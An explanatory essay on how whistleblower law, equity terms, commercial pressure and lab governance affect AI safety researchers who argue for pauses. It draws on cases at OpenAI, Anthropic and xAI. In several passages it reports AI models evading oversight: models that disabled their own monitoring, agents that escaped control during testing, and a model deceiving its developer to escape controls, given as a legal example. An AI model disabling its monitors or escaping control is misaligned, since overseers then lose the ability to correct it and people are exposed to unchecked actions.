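In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over an alleged leak: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever and said it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

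Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, removed anything sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this confidential, since the company's leaders had discussed similar dates in public.

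He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for a memo he sent to some of the directors after a security incident. The memo called the company's protection against foreign spies inadequate. He claimed that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security. If his account of the dismissal meeting is right, OpenAI's claim in October 2026 that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns is wrong, but no document from that meeting is public.

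The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, the previous month after a leave of absence. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. The reported reason was alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague, not a leak. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

Before her dismissal, Beiermeister opposed ChatGPT's planned adult mode. She told colleagues that it could harm users, that OpenAI could not adequately keep teenagers away from the material, and that the company's protection against child-exploitation content was too weak. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. It shelved adult mode two months later. That makes her concerns look reasonable in hindsight, but it does not show whether the discrimination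 complaint was genuine.

A court may examine a similar dispute at xAI. Devin Kim, an early employee who led work on research tools for the chatbot Grok, has sued the company and its owner, SpaceX. He alleges that xAI dismissed him for warning about dangerous outputs, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, something no outsider has been able to do in the OpenAI cases.

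### Non-disparagement terms and vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also put financial pressure on people after they left. Employees received part of their pay as equity, a share in the company's future profits, which they earned gradually. At most companies, employees who leave keep their vested equity, meaning the part they have already earned.

OpenAI gave departing employees a separation agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company and prohibited them from revealing that the ban existed. According to documents that the journalist Kelsey Piper published in Vox, the company could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign, usually within 60 days. It could also exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged, which would leave them unable to sell their equity.

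Under these terms, long-serving employees stood to lose the most money by criticizing the lab because they had the most equity, and they were also the people who knew the most. The terms also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former researcher was silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he has said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. He expected to lose it, but OpenAI changed its policy within weeks, so the refusal probably cost him much less than he feared.

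Vox's first article appeared on 17 May, days after Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would if someone refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed the company to cancel equity. He may have signed them without studying the details, but he was still responsible for them.

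OpenAI removed the terms from its standard agreements and released former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, noted that Anthropic dropped similar terms and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that the company's agreements had broken federal whistleblower rules. AIWI knew of no public action in response.

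Kokotajlo's refusal helped change a policy because he was willing to lose the money and a journalist obtained the documents. By its own account, OpenAI had made little use of what it gave up. It kept its ordinary confidentiality rules and enforced them against Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

### What the law protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected lab employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), these include theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage, and deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

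An alignment researcher probably meets that definition, but a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not. Contractors do not meet it. The law covers someone whose job includes assessing the risk of an incident, even if none has occurred.

A covered employee can report two kinds of problem:

- The lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The danger must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a model that evades control.
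- The lab has broken the act, for example by departing from its safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, so a reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection. They can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not mention journalists, outside evaluators or researchers at other labs.

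Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on the response, and inform officers and directors every quarter. An employee who is punished for a report can sue, but must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, unrelated reasons. This rule suits disputes like those at OpenAI, where the employer may have had both legitimate and retaliatory reasons.

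SB 53 still would not have settled those disputes easily. It took effect too late to protect Aschenbrenner. It was in force when OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, but the harms she warned about were not catastrophic as the law defines the term. The law probably covered Korbak and Balesni, and their complaints to managers about monitorability might qualify for protection if they described a specific danger. Their messages to METR and Greenblatt would not qualify, so those messages could give OpenAI an independent reason for the dismissals.

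The European Union's rules cover more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who reasonably believe what they report is true. They can report within the company or go directly to a regulator. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If the company punishes them, it has to prove it did so for a reason other than the report.

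The national laws that implement the EU whistleblower directive may not protect someone who works for an American lab in San Francisco, even if the lab sells the model in Europe. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters come under British law instead, which can protect employees who warn of a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about illegal conduct, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Companies could not use contracts to make them give up these rights. Congress had not passed the bill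 by the autumn of 2026, and House Democrats had to ask Altman for a voluntary promise.

### A lawful but reckless training run

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether models might escape human control. Her lab is about to start a much longer RL run than any before it. An earlier version of the model twice switched off its own monitoring, and she thinks the lab's systems would miss a third attempt. The lab has followed its framework, and no law forbids the run. This scenario is realistic, since The Hans India reported that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring.

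Her job makes her a covered employee under SB 53. She has no violation to report, but she may be able to report a specific and substantial danger. The two earlier incidents help her considerably, because dated records of a model disabling its monitors give her reasonable cause for concern, rather than just an opinion that the model is too capable. She would still have to explain how that behavior could lead to deaths or losses on the scale the law requires, and courts have not yet decided how direct the connection must be.

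| What she does | SB 53 | EU rules, if she worked in an EU office | The federal bill, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager | Protected if the danger is specific and catastrophic | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Reports to a regulator | Protected if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority, on the same condition | Protected on the same condition | Protected on the same condition |
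| Sends the records to an outside evaluator without permission | No | No | No |
| Talks to a journalist | No | Only if the authorities have failed to act, or the danger is imminent or obvious | No |

The entries in the European column depend on whether the training run is lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless run might violate the Act even if the lab followed its own framework.

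In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that this model could not. But it admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect tests, according to Fortune (2026). An employee who thought those tests were misleading could have reported a suspected violation, and the law would have protected her even if OpenAI turned out to be right.

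What a lab writes in its framework therefore affects how much protection its staff have. If a lab promises to pause under certain conditions, continuing anyway is a violation that employees can report. If it removes the promise, as Anthropic did with its general pledge in February 2026, employees have to rely on the argument about catastrophic danger, which is harder to make.

Even a protected report might not affect the training run. SB 53 does not let the researcher or the attorney general halt training during an investigation. The law also did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

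Her report could still give the state information it cannot easily get elsewhere. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, in which he alleged that the company had answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. He also said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which suggests that the state can act against dangerous development without a rule banning a particular training run. But he sued four months after the attack, and an RL run could finish well before a court ruled on it.

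If the lab dismissed her after the report, she could sue to get her job back, and the lab would have to prove its reasons. Her case would be much weaker if she had also sent the records to a friend at METR, even with good intentions, because the lab could then cite the unauthorised disclosure. To stay protected, she would have to send her evidence to her manager or the attorney general, and get written permission before discussing it with the outside experts best able to judge whether she was right.

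## Commercial pressure and its effect on dissent

A researcher with full legal protection can still lose the argument for a delay, because a delay costs the lab money and may help a competitor. Executives have to weigh a danger that nobody can measure well against costs their finance staff can estimate. Many colleagues who might support a delay also own shares in the company.

People who leave a lab rarely describe commercial pressure precisely. Mrinank Sharma wrote in his resignation letter from Anthropic that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns*. The article mentioned investors and competition with OpenAI, but Sharma did not say in that passage where the pressure came from.

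### What a two-week pause costs

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had passed a run rate of $40 billion a year, which is what it would earn if recent sales continued for 12 months. This revenue comes from models OpenAI has already trained, and customers would keep paying for them during a pause in training. An executive who opposes a two-week pause might quote the $1.5 billion or so that OpenAI earns in two weeks at that rate, but the pause would not cost that amount.

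A pause delays revenue from the next model. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion after it launched Astra, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Even if Astra caused the whole $10 billion increase in annualised revenue, launching it two weeks later would have cost OpenAI only about $385 million in sales.

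OpenAI could lose more if customers left during the delay. If customers who provide 2% of its revenue moved to a rival and stayed for a year, the company would lose $800 million. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, so an executive who wants to launch can assume a higher one than a researcher who wants to wait.

The lab also pays for its chips whether or not it trains the model on them. OpenAI limited this loss in August by giving most of Astra's computing power to other models, but it had presumably considered that work less urgent. Labs use each model to help build the next, so delaying one can delay its successors.

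Monitoring, unlike a pause, costs money for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% extra inference compute, so a lab whose agents use 10,000 chips needs another 2,000 to monitor them. A lab with only 12,000 chips would have to run a sixth fewer agents than it could without monitoring. A researcher who asks for permanent monitoring may be asking the lab to give up more than one who asks for a short pause.

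These costs are harder to accept when a company has already promised to spend the money it expects to earn. *Anthropic-IPO*, a report on the German financial site finanzen.net, put Anthropic's payment commitments at about $901 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $71 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, or $1.4 billion a week, slightly more than the company's average weekly revenue in the third quarter. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that its revenue varies with customers' use while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

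A few weeks' delay would not bankrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. The commitments put more pressure on someone who wants the company to grow more slowly for years than on someone who wants a short delay.

### Rivals' releases and OpenAI's competitor clause

When a rival releases a stronger model, a lab loses more by waiting to release its own. OpenAI's testers experienced this pressure when executives rushed GPT-4o out before Google's conference. The rival's release also weakens the safety argument for waiting. If criminals can already use another company's model to find software flaws, a lab prevents fewer attacks by holding back its own. A researcher who argued that the lab's model was dangerous now has to show how much danger it would add.

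OpenAI wrote this reasoning into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier lab releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models. The framework sets several conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
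- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions stop OpenAI from quietly copying a careless competitor, and the company does not appear to have announced any such adjustment. But the last condition lets the least careful lab influence everyone else's minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 80%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. It would only need to judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, and its executives would make that judgement while losing customers to the rival.

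If a lab's framework has a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards under certain conditions, that clause affects what staff can report under California law. A lab that uses the clause is still following its framework, so an employee who objected would have to show that the company had not met the conditions.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. Anthropic now says it would delay a model if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI removed explicit bans on military uses from its policies in 2024, and Fortune (2026) cited both companies' changes as effects of competition.

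Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with Time magazine. He said that stopping training at Anthropic wouldn't help anyone, and that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab doesn't stop the others. If the most careful developer drops out, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. The lab that paused would also lose the advanced models it needs for safety research, and some of its influence over governments and the rest of the industry.

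Anthropic also had reason to think the old promise had become unworkable. Researchers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and an all-or-nothing rule gives a company an incentive to conclude that it hasn't. A single company may also be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards. On this view, publishing regular reports on the remaining risk is more honest than leaving in place a promise that the company expects to break and that employees and governments might rely on.

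This is a serious defence, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which every lab can believe about itself. It also leaves out how the promise helped staff. Before February, a researcher could point to a written rule and argue that Anthropic had to stop. Now the researcher has to convince executives both that the danger is significant and that the company is far enough ahead. Anthropic is least likely to be far ahead when competition is most intense, which is also when staff would most need the rule.

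However, Anthropic has slowed down even without the pledge. It paused risky training environments in August and later postponed pretraining its next model. Such pauses are now at the executives' discretion.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on RL research and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He resigned around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he argued that Anthropic's good intentions had made it harder for the company to slow down.

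He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its staff are unusually altruistic. But if they think their company will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He found that any decision that risked putting the company behind needed a very strong justification. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He includes the dropped pledge among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

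Zarkesh thinks this has sped up the race because Anthropic pushed the frontier, helped Chinese developers who trained their models on its outputs, and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. He also blames the company's distrust of its competitors and China for hampering cooperation.

Zarkesh attributes that distrust to the way Anthropic justifies its speed. Anthropic says that others would lead the race less responsibly, so it has an interest in thinking badly of its competitors. If its staff came to trust OpenAI more, they would find it harder to defend their own work. He says he only saw how much this had affected his own thinking after he left.

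This challenges the assumption Kaplan's defence depends on, but does not show that the assumption is false. Anthropic may have an interest in distrusting OpenAI and still be right to do so. For example, OpenAI gave its outside evaluators much less access than Altman had promised. Zarkesh also does not estimate how quickly OpenAI and Google would have advanced without Anthropic. They had strong reasons to compete with each other anyway.

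Nobody at Anthropic appears to have answered the letter publicly, though Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November defended staying ahead as a way to influence other labs. Zarkesh accepts that this influence has value, and he gives the company "a great deal of credit" for admitting outside evaluators, delaying pretraining and moving researchers to safety work. He and Amodei disagree about whether the influence is worth the extra speed.

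Zarkesh's argument is useful to a researcher who wants a joint slowdown. Colleagues can find a reasonable objection to any proposal, since no measure of progress is perfect. He suggests that even Anthropic may find it hard to tell whether it objects because of the proposal itself or because of its own competitive position. He praises OpenAI for publishing its perplexity data without knowing whether others would do the same, but recognises that limits based on perplexity might favour OpenAI.

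### Employee equity

Labs pay many of their researchers partly in shares, so a researcher who asks for a delay can lose money by it. An Anthropic employee with 20,000 shares, for example, would have held about $1.9 million in stock at $97.17, the closing price on the first day of trading. If the employee helped persuade the company to postpone a model and the price fell 10% from that level, they would lose about $194,000. Their colleagues would lose money too, which makes it harder to ask for their support. OpenAI's staff had a similar interest in November 2023, when Altman's dismissal threatened a planned share sale.

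The amounts are much larger for the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Kaplan, whom Anthropic put in charge of its safety policy in 2024, held about 242 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 5% fall in the price would cost him about $1 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price. They still have a reason to want one, because a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.

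A stock-market listing can also make employees more independent. Before a listing, they often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and OpenAI once threatened to exclude former staff who refused its terms. Once employees can sell on the open market, a lab has less control over their savings. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff, and *Anthropic-IPO* noted that some employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day. Someone who has sold enough shares to live on can resign or speak publicly at much less personal risk than someone still waiting for their shares to vest.

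### Who can refuse at a listed company

Anthropic and OpenAI raced to go public because each thought the first listing would influence how investors valued both companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, while OpenAI may not list until 2027. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion worth at the offer price.

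These investors have little power over the company's decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
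| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

A fund manager who wanted Anthropic to end a training pause could not outvote the founders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the people its conduct affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company told investors its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning helps anyone inside the company who argues for caution, because shareholders will find it harder to claim that a pause surprised them.

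Anthropic's governance structure protects the founders from investors more clearly than it protects researchers from the founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* described a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and the founders have a majority among the shareholders, who elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous model, the trust might be sure of only three votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in the same article that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point.

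Employees' Class E shares have no economic value but may matter in such a dispute. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, employees could help the founders weaken the trust, or protect it by refusing. This power may not last. If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

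Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on the company's staff to explain what a model can do.

It is too early to know how these arrangements work under financial pressure. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, so executives will sometimes have to decide whether to pause a release just before they report those results. Internal debates also become more sensitive at a listed company because news of a failed safety test could move the share price.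 This gives lawyers another reason to restrict what researchers tell outsiders.

### Fear of antitrust law

The main drawback of a pause is that rivals may keep going. A researcher could avoid much of this problem by proposing that the leading labs all pause for the same period. Labs have been reluctant to negotiate such a deal because they fear it would break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output.

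They have reason to worry, because the Sherman Act of 1890 allows prison sentences of up to ten years, and companies that lose private lawsuits may have to pay three times the damage they caused. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for safety.

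Labs can reduce the antitrust risk by working on technical safety standards or asking the government to impose a limit, since American law generally protects joint petitions. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. A lab that cites antitrust law but has never asked may be using the law as an excuse. OpenAI took a more cautious step when it published its perplexity data, because a company can publish information about itself without making an agreement.

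Legal doubt makes it harder for a researcher to argue for a pause, because executives can reject a joint pause as illegal and a unilateral one as too expensive. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would pace development only with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's delay in pretraining shows that it was willing to slow down alone for a short time, though it had not offered to do so indefinitely.

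### Government hostility

A lab that slows down also risks damaging its relations with the US government, which can be both its customer and its regulator. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed executives at other companies what might happen if they put their principles before the government's wishes.

By July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that positions like this had strained the company's relations with policymakers, developers and partners while it was preparing to go public. A researcher who asked the company to take another unpopular position would have added to that strain.

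However, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The essay distinguished this from a pause by the company itself, which would prevent it from building a more dangerous model. A suspension after release may even discourage candour, if executives worry that an internal warning will become grounds for the next order.

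### When caution pays

Some commercial pressures favour the dissenter. Companies want software that behaves predictably, and Amodei has argued that business customers want models people can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A reputation for caution also helps a lab recruit. Zarkesh wrote that he joined Anthropic largely because he believed in its founding purpose. A lab that loses this reputation may have to pay more to attract similar people, or may fail to attract them.

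Accidents are expensive too. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes said a failure could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Ignoring warnings can cost far more than a short delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years. The maximum payment is about 12 times the $1.5 billion in sales that OpenAI made in two weeks.

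Investors may also tolerate more caution than executives fear. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors would discount the shares because of the company's public mission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic then told investors about its delay in pretraining and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic still sold its shares for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The delay did not prevent a record sale, although this doesn't show that investors liked the delay, since they had many other reasons to buy. An employee can now cite the sale against a claim that the market would never accept a pause.

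Customers don't always want more safety. Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep a business customer's prompts and answers, but later reversed the decision. Stored records can help a lab investigate misuse, but many companies don't want anyone else to hold their confidential data. Zarkesh cited the reversal as another case of a safety policy being abandoned because of competition.

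Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab that prevents such an incident therefore protects its competitors too, but bears the cost of the delay alone, so it has less reason to be careful than if it received the whole benefit.

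Liability gives the least protection against the disasters that worry researchers most. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell described how people take too little care when they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage, the owners would lose at most the value of their shares, and other people would bear the rest. Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophe on that scale. A researcher who warns about a data breach can appeal to the company's financial interest, but one who warns about losing control of AI needs executives to care about losses the company would never have to pay for.
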